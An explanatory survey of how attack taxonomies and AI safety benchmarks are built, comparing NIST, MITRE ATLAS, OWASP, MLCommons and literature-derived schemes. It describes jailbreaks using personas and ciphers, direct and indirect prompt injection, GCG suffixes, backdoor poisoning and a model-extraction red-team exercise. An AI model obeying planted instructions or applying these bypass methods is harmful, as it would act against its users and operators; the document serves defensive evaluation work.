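# How taxonomies of attacks on AI systems and safety benchmarks are built and compared

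## What attack taxonomies and safety benchmarks are

An attack taxonomy sorts attacks on AI systems into defined categories, along one or more dimensions such as the attacker's goal or which part of the system the attacker can reach. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, for comparing how safely AI systems behave. A benchmark designer needs a list of things to test before writing any tests, and a taxonomy supplies such a list.

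Benchmarks are older than AI safety. Computer scientists have long used them to rank systems on shared test sets, and the highest-scoring system counts as the state of the art. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways safety benchmarks differ from other benchmarks. First, they are normative, because someone has to decide what is harmful before measuring it. Second, they depend on how people use the system, since the chemistry knowledge that makes a model a good tutor can also help a poisoner. The paper gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-5. GPT-5 knows more and writes more coherently, but it may be less safe because, unlike GPT-2, it can produce a weapon design.

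A benchmark also differs from red teaming, in which testers probe a system as an adversary would, changing their approach as they go, to find flaws that nobody has listed yet. A benchmark keeps its cases fixed so that two systems, or one system before and after an update, take the same test. The two overlap a little, because testers can automate some red teaming. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, gives checks on refusals as an example, though it leaves red teaming as a whole out of its guidance on evaluations.

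### Who uses them

Security teams use a taxonomy as a checklist and as a shared vocabulary. An engineer who reports an "indirect prompt injection", for example, does not need to describe the attack at length to the next team. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for everyone who designs, develops, deploys, evaluates or governs AI systems, and they hope that a common language will inform later standards. Researchers can use the same categories to see which attacks a new defence has not yet been tested against.

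Benchmarks have a similar mix of readers. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a chatbot safety benchmark from the nonprofit industry association MLCommons and names three groups it serves: companies that build models, companies that put those models into products, and standards bodies and policymakers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* includes business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. A developer wants a test to show which category the model failed in and on which prompts, while a buyer may only want a grade to compare with a competitor's.

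### The threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A claim that a system resists attack means little until the reader knows which attacker the claim is about.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals of attacks on generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content. An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system (availability), make it perform wrongly in the attacker's favour (integrity), extract protected information from it (privacy), or get round its owner's limits on its use (misuse).

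Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows it fully, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and works through the ordinary interface. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might know a model's architecture but not its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. White-box tests show the worst case, while black-box tests come closer to what most outsiders can do. Attackers can partly make up for knowing less by developing an attack on a model whose parameters are public and then trying it on a closed one.

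An attacker's access to a model is separate from their knowledge of it. Someone who understands a model perfectly may still only be able to type into a chat window, which is called query access. Other attackers control some of the training data, can change the model itself, or can edit the documents and web pages that the system will read. For example, a customer who tries to talk a shop's customer-service chatbot into an unauthorised refund has query access. A rival might instead plant text in the product reviews that the chatbot reads, and a defence that screens only customers' messages would miss that attack.

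### The main attack families

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model misclassifies it. The standard examples come from image recognition, where researchers have made systems label stop signs as speed-limit signs.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model before others adopt it. One form leaves a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input, such as a white square in a picture, and then does what the attacker chose.

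Privacy attacks extract information that the system should keep private. An attacker may find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, recover passages the model memorised, or reconstruct details of the model's design.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce output its safety training should make it refuse. Some jailbreaks exploit a conflict between following instructions and staying safe, for example by telling the model to play a character with no scruples. Others exploit gaps in the safety training, by writing the request in a cipher or a less common language that the model understands but that rarely appeared in that training.

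Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, who types instructions that override those of the application's developer. The user may be attempting a jailbreak, trying to read the developer's hidden instructions, or trying to misuse a tool that the system can operate.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data the system reads, such as a web page or email, to make it act against its user. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The user is usually the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

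Denial of service keeps legitimate users from getting timely answers. An attacker can send inputs that take an unusual amount of computation to process, or plant text that makes an assistant carry out a long, useless task.

These names describe different aspects of an attack. "Poisoning" refers to the stage at which the attacker acts, "privacy attack" to the aim, and "indirect prompt injection" to the route. One attack can therefore belong to several families. A malicious email that makes an assistant forward private messages is both an indirect prompt injection and a privacy attack. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy.

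### Attacks and hazards

An attack is an action by an adversary, and it can create a hazard. Ghosh and colleagues follow the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. Suppose a fraudster gives a chatbot an unscrupulous persona and asks it to write a letter, supposedly from a bank, requesting pensioners' account details. Assigning the persona is the attack, the letter is the hazard, and the harm comes when a pensioner loses money.

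Some schemes classify attacks and some classify hazards. AILuminate classifies hazards, with twelve categories in three groups. Physical hazards include violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. Nonphysical hazards include hate, defamation and nonviolent crimes such as fraud. Contextual hazards, which are sexual content and specialised advice, are acceptable in some products and unacceptable in others. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks. They treat misuse as a single attacker goal, whatever the forbidden content, because the same techniques often work across many kinds of misuse. A fraudulent letter and a recipe for nerve gas would therefore fall under one heading in their scheme but two in AILuminate's. Their scheme also separates attacks that use a persona from attacks that use a cipher, a distinction AILuminate's categories don't make.

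An attack can occur without a hazard, and vice versa. If a vulnerable person asks a chatbot about self-harm in plain words, without trying to trick it, a bad answer is still hazardous. A planted instruction that makes an assistant return an empty reply is a successful attack on availability, but the reply contains nothing that a content scheme would classify as hazardous.

A label that appears in both schemes can mean different things in each. In AILuminate, "privacy" covers responses that expose someone's sensitive personal information, such as a home address or bank account number. Vassilev and colleagues also include the theft of a model's parameters, which need not expose anyone's personal information.

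### One test case from goal to score

The bank letter can serve as an invented test case. The harmful goal is to obtain a letter that a fraudster could use, and the case writer turns that goal into a plain request. The tester may send the request as it is or first apply an attack, by adding a persona or encoding it with a cipher.

The tester sends the request to the system under test, which is often more than a model. A commercial chatbot may also include developer instructions and filters, and any of these parts can block the letter. For example, the chatbot might refuse the plain request but write the letter when the tester adds the persona.

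A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, now decides whether each response was unsafe. Under AILuminate's standard, a response may describe a nonviolent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. Annotators judge the response, not the prompt, so the refusal passes even though the request was criminal. The letter is a little harder to judge because the same guidance allows characters in a story to say things that the chatbot should not say in its own voice, and the chatbot wrote the letter in character. But a finished letter that is ready to send enables fraud, so the judge marks it unsafe.

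The tester then adds the verdict to the others. The benchmark might have a hundred fraud cases and a hundred hate cases, and the tester might run each case in three ways.

| Unsafe responses per 100 cases (invented) | Plain request | With persona | With cipher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | 4 | 31 | 9 |
| Hate | 2 | 8 | 22 |

The scoring rule turns these counts into a result that readers can compare, such as the share of attacks that succeeded, the share of safe responses, or a grade. AILuminate has five grades, from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons also publishes a jailbreak benchmark that first establishes a baseline grade and then applies publicly known jailbreaks. It reports the fall in performance, per hazard and overall, as the "resilience gap". In the invented table, the chatbot answers 96 per cent of plain fraud requests safely and an average of 80 per cent of disguised ones across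 the two attacks, so the gap is 16 points.

For an AI agent, a system that takes actions with tools, the test case is a task and its environment. The tester might ask an assistant to summarise an inbox in which one email contains hidden instructions. The judge then has to check what the agent did, because the agent could write a good summary and also send a private file to an attacker.

A taxonomy determines which cases the writers produce. AILuminate's official test set, for example, has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard category. Splitting fraud into two categories under the same rule would double the number of fraud prompts and give fraud more weight in the total. The taxonomy can also shape the judging. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark with 314 risk categories from regulations and policies, gives its judge model separate instructions for each category.

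Finally, the taxonomy determines how the scores are grouped. A report that sorted the table by hazard alone would show 20 unsafe responses per hundred for fraud under attack and 15 for hate, but not that personas cause most of the unsafe responses for fraud and ciphers most of those for hate. Omitting an attack has a larger effect, because it can change which hazard looks worse for the same chatbot. If the designer's list had no entry for ciphers, the report would show 31 unsafe responses per hundred for fraud and 8 for hate. If it listed only ciphers, the report would show 9 for fraud and 22 for hate.

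### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements or different raters give the same result. If two people judge the same hundred responses and agree on 97, a system's score depends little on who judges it, but if they agree on only 60, it depends heavily on the judge (two people tossing coins would agree on about 50). Shared rules can help raters agree. Under AILuminate's guidance, for instance, annotators lean towards "benign" when a response is truly ambiguous, and having a common default raises agreement whether or not it is the right default. Reliability can also mean a quality of the product rather than of the measurement, as when Ghosh and colleagues write of the "risk and reliability" of AI products.

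Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, give the example of using accuracy on maths problems to support a claim about mathematical reasoning. The accuracy figure may be correct even if the claim is wrong. A safety benchmark can fail in the same way. If an automatic judge counts every response that opens with an apology as a refusal, a chatbot passes when it apologises and then writes the bank letter a fraudster asked for. The judge gives that response the same result every time, so the measurement is perfectly reliable, but it is not a valid measure of refusal.

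## How standards bodies and industry groups classify attacks

Computer scientists were classifying attacks on machine learning long before chatbot jailbreaks existed. Marco Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed three axes for classifying these attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and developed them in *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010). They had in mind systems such as spam filters, which learn from examples to separate harmful items from harmless ones.

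The three axes are influence, security violation and specificity. Influence is whether the attacker interferes with training. A causative attack changes what the model learns, while an exploratory attack exploits the model as it is. Security violation is the kind of damage done. An integrity attack gets harmful items past the filter, and an availability attack causes so many errors that people can no longer rely on the filter. Specificity is whether the attack is targeted, meaning it concerns a particular item, or indiscriminate, meaning any item of a broad kind will do.

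The three axes have two values each, which makes eight kinds of attack. In a causative, targeted attack on availability, for example, a company might try to make a rival miss a customer's invitation to bid for a contract. It sends the rival spam full of words that the invitation will probably contain. When the rival's spam filter next learns from recent spam, it starts to block messages with those words, including the invitation. A spammer who misspells words to get any of his messages past a filter is making an exploratory, indiscriminate attack on integrity.

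Security researchers still use the terms "integrity", "availability" and "targeted" for attacks. They now usually call causative attacks "poisoning", and evasion is the standard example of an exploratory attack on integrity. Jailbreaks fit the axes less well. Calling a jailbreak an attack on integrity would put it in the same category as indirect prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim. The axes also leave out how much the attacker knows about the system.

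### NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues wanted a standard terminology that would unify earlier schemes. They first divide AI systems into predictive systems, such as spam filters, which assign labels or numbers, and generative systems. Within each type, they sort attacks by the stage of the system's life when the attacker acts and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Each entry in the taxonomy is a class of attack, such as evasion or model extraction, and their diagrams connect each class to a goal and the capability it requires.

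Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker may have against predictive AI. The attacker may control some of the training data, the labels on that data, the model's parameters, its source code, or the test data (the inputs the model receives after training), or may only be able to send queries. Some attacks need more than one of these capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data, to plant the trigger, and test data, to use it.

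The energy-latency attack, a denial of service by means of inputs that are slow to process, shows how the dimensions work together. A reader looking for it in the scheme would go through these steps:

- The system is predictive AI, for example an image classifier.
- The attacker acts at the deployment stage, after training has finished.
- The goal is to disrupt availability, which has the identifier NISTAML.01.
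- The capability is query access.
- The leaf, meaning a category with no further subdivisions, is "energy-latency", NISTAML.014.

Each attack also gets a separate label for how much the attacker knows about the model. Energy-latency attacks, for example, need only black-box access, so an operator cannot prevent them by keeping the model's design secret.

The identifiers come from an index at the front of the document, and the index is less orderly than the dimensions suggest. Indirect prompt injection has the same number, NISTAML.015, under all three of its goals, while model poisoning has three different numbers, for availability, integrity and supply chain. The index gives supply chain a heading of the same rank as the goals, although it describes how the attacker gets in. The diagram for generative AI includes "increased computation" under availability, but the generative part of the index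 has no such entry. In June 2025 NIST posted a notice of an error on the first page of Vassilev and colleagues' index, which it plans to correct in a later revision, so anyone who uses the numbers should check them against the body of the document.

Vassilev and colleagues based their taxonomy mostly on published research, but they also talked to specialists, did their own research and took comments on a draft. They chose the attacks that were "most widely studied and currently effective". They do not claim to be exhaustive, because one preprint server alone held more than 11,354 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024. An attack can therefore be included because academics have studied it a lot, and the index does not record whether anyone has used it against a real product. The taxonomy excludes accidental failures, as well as conventional attacks on the computers that run a model,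 which older cybersecurity taxonomies cover.

NIST published the 2023 edition of the taxonomy in January 2024 and the current edition in March 2025. It highlights two changes in the current edition, a restructured section on generative AI and the new index. NIST kept the broad dimensions of the earlier edition, which Vassilev and colleagues arranged by learning method, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

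The fourth goal of attacks on generative AI also changed, though less visibly. In the 2023 edition it was "abuse", which meant repurposing someone else's system through indirect prompt injection, for example to spread malicious code. In the 2025 edition it is "misuse", which means getting around the owner's restrictions and includes jailbreaks. A company that classified incidents under the old heading would have to reclassify them, even though the two words look interchangeable and "abuse" is still among the new edition's keywords.

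### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Security teams have long used its ATT&CK catalogue, which describes how intruders behave inside computer networks. MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) applies the same format to attacks on AI.

ATLAS classifies techniques, the methods an attacker uses at individual steps of an attack. It groups them under tactics, which are what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step, such as getting into the network or avoiding detection. Tactics differ from the goals in NIST's scheme, which describe the final damage. ATLAS describes a whole attack as a path through several tactics.

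CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training firm, describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked one of the company's own models, which approved or denied requests for cloud resources. The team queried the model enough to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have denied. Sending queries falls under the tactic "AI Model Access", and building the copy falls under "AI Attack Staging", the only two tactics unique to ATLAS. The other 14 come from ATT&CK, because an intruder looking for an AI system behaves much like any other intruder until he reaches it.

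A defender can use a path of this kind to see where to intervene. Microsoft's defenders, for example, might have noticed the unusual volume of queries before the red team finished copying the model. In NIST's scheme, the same exercise would be a model extraction followed by an evasion, which is accurate but gives less detail about the order of events.

The latest release for which this report has published counts is 2026.05, which MITRE (2026) dates to 27 May. It has 16 tactics and 101 techniques. CyberDefenders puts the total at about 170 when counting sub-techniques, which are more specific versions of a technique, separately. EC-Council, a certification body, gives the same total and also reports 35 mitigations. The launch figures come from MITRE (2021), and the September 2025 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

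| ATLAS release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 70 | 57 |

The columns of MITRE's matrix have barely changed in five years, but the number of techniques has more than tripled. About half of that increase came in the eight months to May 2026, when MITRE was adding techniques for attacking AI agents. MITRE had partners working on that subject, which partly explains the increase, so the growth in entries does not measure growth in attacks.

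ATLAS differs most from NIST's taxonomy in its treatment of evidence. Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique one of three maturity levels. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have shown that it works in an academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. A bank deciding what to fix first can filter for realized techniques, although an attack that victims rarely notice may stay at a lower level for a long time.

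Each case study describes an attack and lists the techniques used in it. As the Civic Tech Field Guide's entry *MITRE ATLAS* mentions, the case studies include both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, so not all 57 are incidents with victims. CyberDefenders less accurately calls them real attacks on real systems, though one of its own examples is the Microsoft exercise, in which the company attacked itself.

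Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study for MITRE ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new submission process and a move to monthly releases. It reports that a project with sixteen companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also investigates incidents. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) covers incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human supervision. The investigators mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, those that attackers depend on and that defenders would do best to block.

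Revisions can also change existing entries. In September 2025 MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", because products had moved from chatbots with plugins to agents with tools. The same release added techniques for planting false content in an agent's memory and for stealing data through its tools. Frequent releases keep the catalogue close to current products but make comparisons over time harder. If a company covered 60 of the 66 techniques in September 2025 and then did nothing more, its coverage would fall from 91 per cent to at most 59 per cent by May 2026. CyberDefenders advises people to cite the release along with the number.

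### The OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit whose volunteers publish free security guidance, including a well-known list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. In 2023, volunteers led by Steve Wilson produced a similar list for applications that use large language models. They revised it for 2025, and in December 2025 OWASP added a separate top ten for agentic applications, which are built around AI agents.

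Each entry in these lists is a risk to an application. According to the project leaders' introduction to the 2023 list, nearly 500 people joined the group and more than 125 contributed actively. The group wrote up 43 candidate threats in about a month and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. A small team then worked on each remaining entry, and the public could comment on the drafts. For the 2025 edition, the volunteers again brainstormed, voted and collected feedback from practitioners. They added an entry on leaked system prompts, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, because many contributors had asked for one.

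The evidence is therefore the participants' experience. OWASP's list for web applications has a firmer basis. For the 2021 edition, its editors chose eight of the ten categories from test data on more than 500,000 applications and the other two from a survey. No comparable data existed for language-model applications in 2023, so a vote among practitioners was a reasonable substitute. But volunteers tend to vote for problems they have met or read about, which favours well-publicised attacks over those nobody has looked for.

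Ranking the entries also requires a single order of importance. The 2023 volunteers were to consider a vulnerability's potential impact, how easy it is to exploit and how common it is. These criteria can conflict, and a minor vulnerability that is common may deserve the same rank as a disastrous one that is rare. The right order also depends on the product. "Excessive agency", which means giving a system more power to act than its job requires, is sixth in the 2025 list, but it hardly matters for a chatbot that can only produce text. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable because that depends too much on the application.

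A ranked list of risks is not a taxonomy, though people often use one as if it were, because a taxonomy should have a place for every attack within its scope. OWASP's top ten for LLM applications had a separate entry for "model theft" in 2023. The attack had not gone away by 2025, but that year's edition covered the copying of models under "unbounded consumption", which is mainly about excessive use of computing resources. NIST's index isn't limited to a fixed number of entries, so model theft still has its own, NISTAML.031.

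The entries also describe different kinds of things. In the 2025 list, prompt injection is something an attacker does, sensitive information disclosure is a result, excessive agency is a design fault, and misinformation needs no attacker. If a planted email makes an assistant send out a customer's bank details because the assistant had access it didn't need, three of those entries apply. The agentic list has the same mixture. Its first entry, "agent goal hijack", describes an attack, whereas "cascading failures" describes how a fault spreads from one agent to others, whatever caused it.

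The lists are still useful for setting priorities. A developer with a week to spend on security can read ten entries and start with the first, while NIST's index doesn't show where to start. The categories are less suitable for measuring test coverage or counting incidents. A testing company that claims to cover "all ten OWASP risks" might have tried only one jailbreak for prompt injection, and a company that reports its incidents by OWASP entry may count some of them under three different entries.

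### The MLCommons jailbreak taxonomy

The MLCommons group that published version 0.7 of its jailbreak work in February 2026 was mainly concerned with counting. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) classifies jailbreaks by mechanism, the way a prompt gets round a model's safeguards. It covers only attacks made in a single message by a user who knows nothing about the model's internals.

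Maple and colleagues object to OWASP's and NIST's schemes because both put very different prompts under the same label. OWASP classes every jailbreak as a prompt injection. The objection also applies to NIST's index, where prompt injection (NISTAML.018) is the only entry under misuse, although the document's text describes individual techniques. If a model fails 30 per cent of tests in such a category, its developer can't tell whether to work on defences against personas or against ciphers. Maple and colleagues also criticise schemes arranged by life-cycle stage, because they put jailbreaks next to poisoning and server faults, which need quite different tests.

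#### Levels and rules

The taxonomy is a tree. The first level separates broad mechanisms, lower levels divide them further, and every prompt ends at a leaf. The attacks within its scope are of four sorts:

- Direct overrides, such as telling the model to ignore its rules or to take on an unrestricted persona.
- Changes of wording that keep the meaning of a harmful request, such as paraphrases.
- Encoding and formatting, in which the attacker disguises the request or puts it inside a rigid structure.
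- Composition, which depends on how the parts of a message fit together, for instance when harmless text surrounds a harmful core.

Maple and colleagues set six requirements for the tree. The classifier considers only the prompt, and the first division is by mechanism. Each prompt goes to exactly one leaf. Each branching point uses a single criterion, so a designer cannot divide one part of a branch by the attacker's intention and another by the format of the text. Every leaf must correspond to prompts that a tester can run, and together the leaves must cover the major families of jailbreak. NIST's index would fail the single-criterion rule because it lists the supply chain among the attacker's goals.

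Under these rules, the fraudster's request for a bank letter falls under direct overrides if it uses a persona and under encoding if it uses a cipher. The fraud doesn't affect the classification. AILuminate's hazard categories already cover it, so a tester can combine the two schemes to report, for example, how often ciphers succeed in fraud cases.

A fraudster might use a persona and a cipher in the same message. If one mechanism dominates under explicit rules, Maple and colleagues assign the prompt to that mechanism's leaf in the taxonomy. Otherwise, they leave the prompt out and reserve such combinations for a later version. Excluding some of the hardest prompts to classify makes it easier to satisfy the rule that each prompt has one leaf. It also leaves a serious gap, because attackers have no reason to avoid combining methods.

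The taxonomy has other large exclusions. Maple and colleagues leave out poisoning, indirect prompt injection, and conversations in which the attacker works up to a request over several messages. They also exclude attacks that rely on other languages, even though they list translation among the major families to cover in their sixth requirement. A good result on tests built from this taxonomy would not show whether a system resists any of these attacks.

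#### How the tree grows

The group first drafted a tree of categories from the top down, starting with general mechanisms. It then worked from the bottom up, fitting individual attacks into the draft and changing the categories when an attack didn't fit. It alternated between the two methods until the tree was stable, and it set rules in advance for when to stop.

In later revisions, new kinds of attack should be added as new leaves, while existing branches keep their meaning and old prompts stay in their current categories. MLCommons plans periodic reviews. This policy is much more conservative than MITRE's and serves a different purpose. A security team wants to know about this month's attacks, but someone comparing a model's scores from 2026 and 2028 needs categories that meant the same thing in both years.

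The headline results will leave out some leaves of the taxonomy because there are far too many possible prompts to test them all. Maple and colleagues put a representative set of mechanisms in a first tier, for the benchmark's reports, and use two further tiers for wider research. They also withhold the exact wording of attacks, which could help real attackers, and recommend controlled access for auditors. Outsiders can therefore check how the categories are defined but cannot fully check what the test set contains.

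#### Why the taxonomy came first

Version 0.5 of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark grouped attacks under descriptive labels without a systematic scheme. Maple and colleagues found that users could not tell which attack mechanisms a model resisted. They also warn that informal collections tend to include too many well-known styles of attack, such as role-play, and too few less familiar ones, so a change in a model's score may come from a change in the mix of attacks.

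The invented chatbot that wrote the bank letter failed on 31 per cent of fraud requests that used a persona and 9 per cent of those in a cipher. If four-fifths of the attacks in this year's test use personas and the rest use ciphers, the overall attack success rate is about 27 per cent. If next year's test reverses those proportions, the rate falls to about 13 per cent, and the chatbot appears twice as safe even though nobody has changed it. With a taxonomy, the tester can fix the proportions in advance or report persona and cipher results separately.

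The second reason is that the judge may do well on average and still misread the responses to one type of attack, for example because they are in an odd format. Maple and colleagues had not yet measured the judge's reliability for each mechanism, and they concluded that publishing comparative results could mislead people. MLCommons therefore states that version 0.7 is "not a Benchmark release".

Starting from a taxonomy doesn't guarantee a better benchmark, because the designers still have to decide how many prompts to write for each leaf and how to weight the mechanisms. Equal weighting is also a choice, since attackers use some mechanisms more often than others. But starting from a taxonomy makes these choices visible, and a critic who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the total.

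### The four schemes side by side

| Scheme | Unit of classification | Evidence | Intended user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI 100-2 | A class of attack, placed by the attacker's goal and capability | Research literature, specialists' advice and comments on a draft | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique at one step of an attack | Academic research, red-team exercises and real incidents, with a maturity level for each technique | Security teams that defend AI systems |
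| OWASP top tens | A risk to an application | The experience and votes of volunteers | Developers and security staff who build applications |
| MLCommons jailbreak taxonomy v0.7 | The mechanism of a single prompt | Documented jailbreaks that a tester can run | Benchmark designers, and the auditors who check their results |

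## How researchers build taxonomies from papers and recorded attacks

A small team cannot read all the research on attacks. For *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) had a language model do much of the reading. It went through 932 papers, and the researchers built a taxonomy with 507 leaves. Other researchers have read a few hundred papers themselves or collected attacks that people made against a working model. These methods produce different lists, partly because each misses different attacks.

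### Extracting attacks from papers

Iyer and colleagues work for the security company Palo Alto Networks. They took their papers from the LLM Security Database, an online collection run by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. The papers date from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026. The taxonomy covers attacks on a model that is already in use, so it leaves out poisoning. The work had four parts:

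1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro listed every named attack in each paper, with a description, an example and the attack's original source. Its instructions were to skip defences, umbrella terms such as "adversarial attacks", and components such as ciphers that are not attacks by themselves. This produced 6,366 mentions of attacks from 863 papers. The other 69 papers had none.
2. Software merged mentions of the same attack under different names, using more than 50 clusters of variants that the researchers had compiled by hand. Some rules blocked merges, so that the general term "gradient-based" would not absorb one particular gradient-based attack. This left 2,521 groups.
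3. The researchers designed a tree of attack types. They started from what the attacker wants and moved the boundaries until each main category called for a different defence.
4. The software then matched groups to leaves. About 5 per cent matched by name, and Gemini placed the rest by their descriptions. The researchers dropped 161 groups that were out of scope or were not attacks.

The remaining groups fill 401 of the 507 leaves. The researchers wrote the other 106, about a fifth of the taxonomy, from the wider security literature or by working out what an attacker could do. One of these is an instruction planted in a calendar invitation. None of the 932 papers in the collection mentions these attacks, though papers elsewhere may. The extra leaves could help a defender prepare for such attacks, but they are not evidence of what the collection contains.

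The leaves also differ greatly in size. Sixty are catch-alls that each hold at least ten distinct attacks, and the largest, for altered images, holds 126. Jailbreaking has 316 leaves and service disruption has 26, but these counts partly depend on how finely the researchers divided each branch and how much published work existed on it.

#### The grid

Iyer and colleagues also sorted the 507 leaves into a grid with four rows for the attacker's target and six columns for the technique. The rows come from STRIDE, a checklist software engineers use to look for threats to a system. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The researchers judged that spoofing and repudiation don't apply to attacks on a model in use, and adapted the other four.

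The first two rows need a rule to separate them. An attack is a safety bypass if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, such as the code for a virus. It is hijacking if it succeeds only when the system does something, such as running that code. A filter on the model's output may catch a safety bypass, but defending against hijacking requires limits on what the system can do.

Each column stands for a layer of defence that the attack gets round. Iyer and colleagues define it by an ideal defence that would stop everything in the column:

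- Instructional: a model that always gives its instructions the right order of priority.
- Persuasion: safety training that social manipulation can't weaken.
- Obfuscation: a model that can decode any disguised text.
- Cross-modal: safety measures that work as well for images and sound as for text.
- Indirect injection: a model that always distinguishes outside data from its user's instructions.
- Model internals: protections in the model's architecture.

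| Number of leaves | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety bypass | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The same attack can belong to different kinds of categories in the tree and the grid. Iyer and colleagues' example is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG uses a model's parameters to search for a string of apparent gibberish that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. In the tree, GCG belongs to a separate branch for methods of generating attacks, because that is how researchers study it. In the grid, it goes under safety bypass and obfuscation,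 because the string it produces gets past filters on the model's input. GCG doesn't quite fit the obfuscation category, since the gibberish has no hidden text for an ideal decoder to recover.

Iyer and colleagues describe the tree and the grid as independent, but they assigned two-thirds of the leaves to columns directly from their position in the tree. They assigned the other 174 leaves to columns individually.

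An empty cell in the grid can mean that the relevant attacks are in another cell. The cell for cross-modal service disruption is empty, but the collection includes a video attack that seems to belong there because it makes a model produce more than 200 times the usual amount of output. That attack was placed in a neighbouring cell. The cell for stealing information through indirect injection is also empty, yet Iyer and colleagues put the data-theft tests of two benchmarks there when they later used the grid to audit benchmarks.

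#### Twenty-nine names for one attack

GCG, a program for generating jailbreaks, appears in 376 of the papers under 29 forms of its name. AutoDAN, another such program, appears in 259 papers under 11 forms. A researcher who counted names would therefore greatly overestimate the number of attacks, and would miss much of the research by searching for only one form of a name.

Merging names can also put different methods in the same group. Iyer and colleagues found 16 such cases when they checked which papers claimed to have invented an attack. The total of 2,521 therefore depends on many small decisions about when two attacks are the same. For instance, "GCG" and "adversarial suffix", the string GCG produces, count as separate groups.

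#### What extraction misses

A specialist read 13 of the papers to check Gemini's work. Gemini had found 76 of the 85 attacks that the papers described in enough detail to understand, and it had invented none. The nine it missed were all lesser-known, even though the papers described them as fully as the famous ones, sometimes in the same paragraph. A taxonomy built this way may therefore be weakest on new or obscure attacks, which a security team is least likely to know already.

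The choice of papers is a larger problem. Promptfoo does not publish formal criteria for including a paper, and the collection contains only English papers from one preprint server. It has 305 papers from the first half of 2026 and three from the first half of 2023. Iyer and colleagues checked the collection against an independent survey, which cites 26 attack papers that were in scope, and found that the collection contained only 8 of them. The taxonomy still covered the techniques in the other 18, because papers in the collection cited them.

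Iyer and colleagues argue that any bias in the database strengthens their case. If it has too many papers on popular attacks, they write, then unpopular attacks are even more neglected than their figures suggest. This seems backwards, because if the database has too many jailbreak papers, other attacks must make up a larger share of the whole literature than of the database.

### Coding papers by hand

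Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) relied much more on human readers in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of security paper that organises earlier research). They collected 272 papers on prompt-based attacks and defences against them, and last updated the collection in May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 helped with a first sort by type of study, medium, and how much access the attacker has. The researchers then reviewed the papers themselves, labelled each one, and revised the categories and labels over several rounds.

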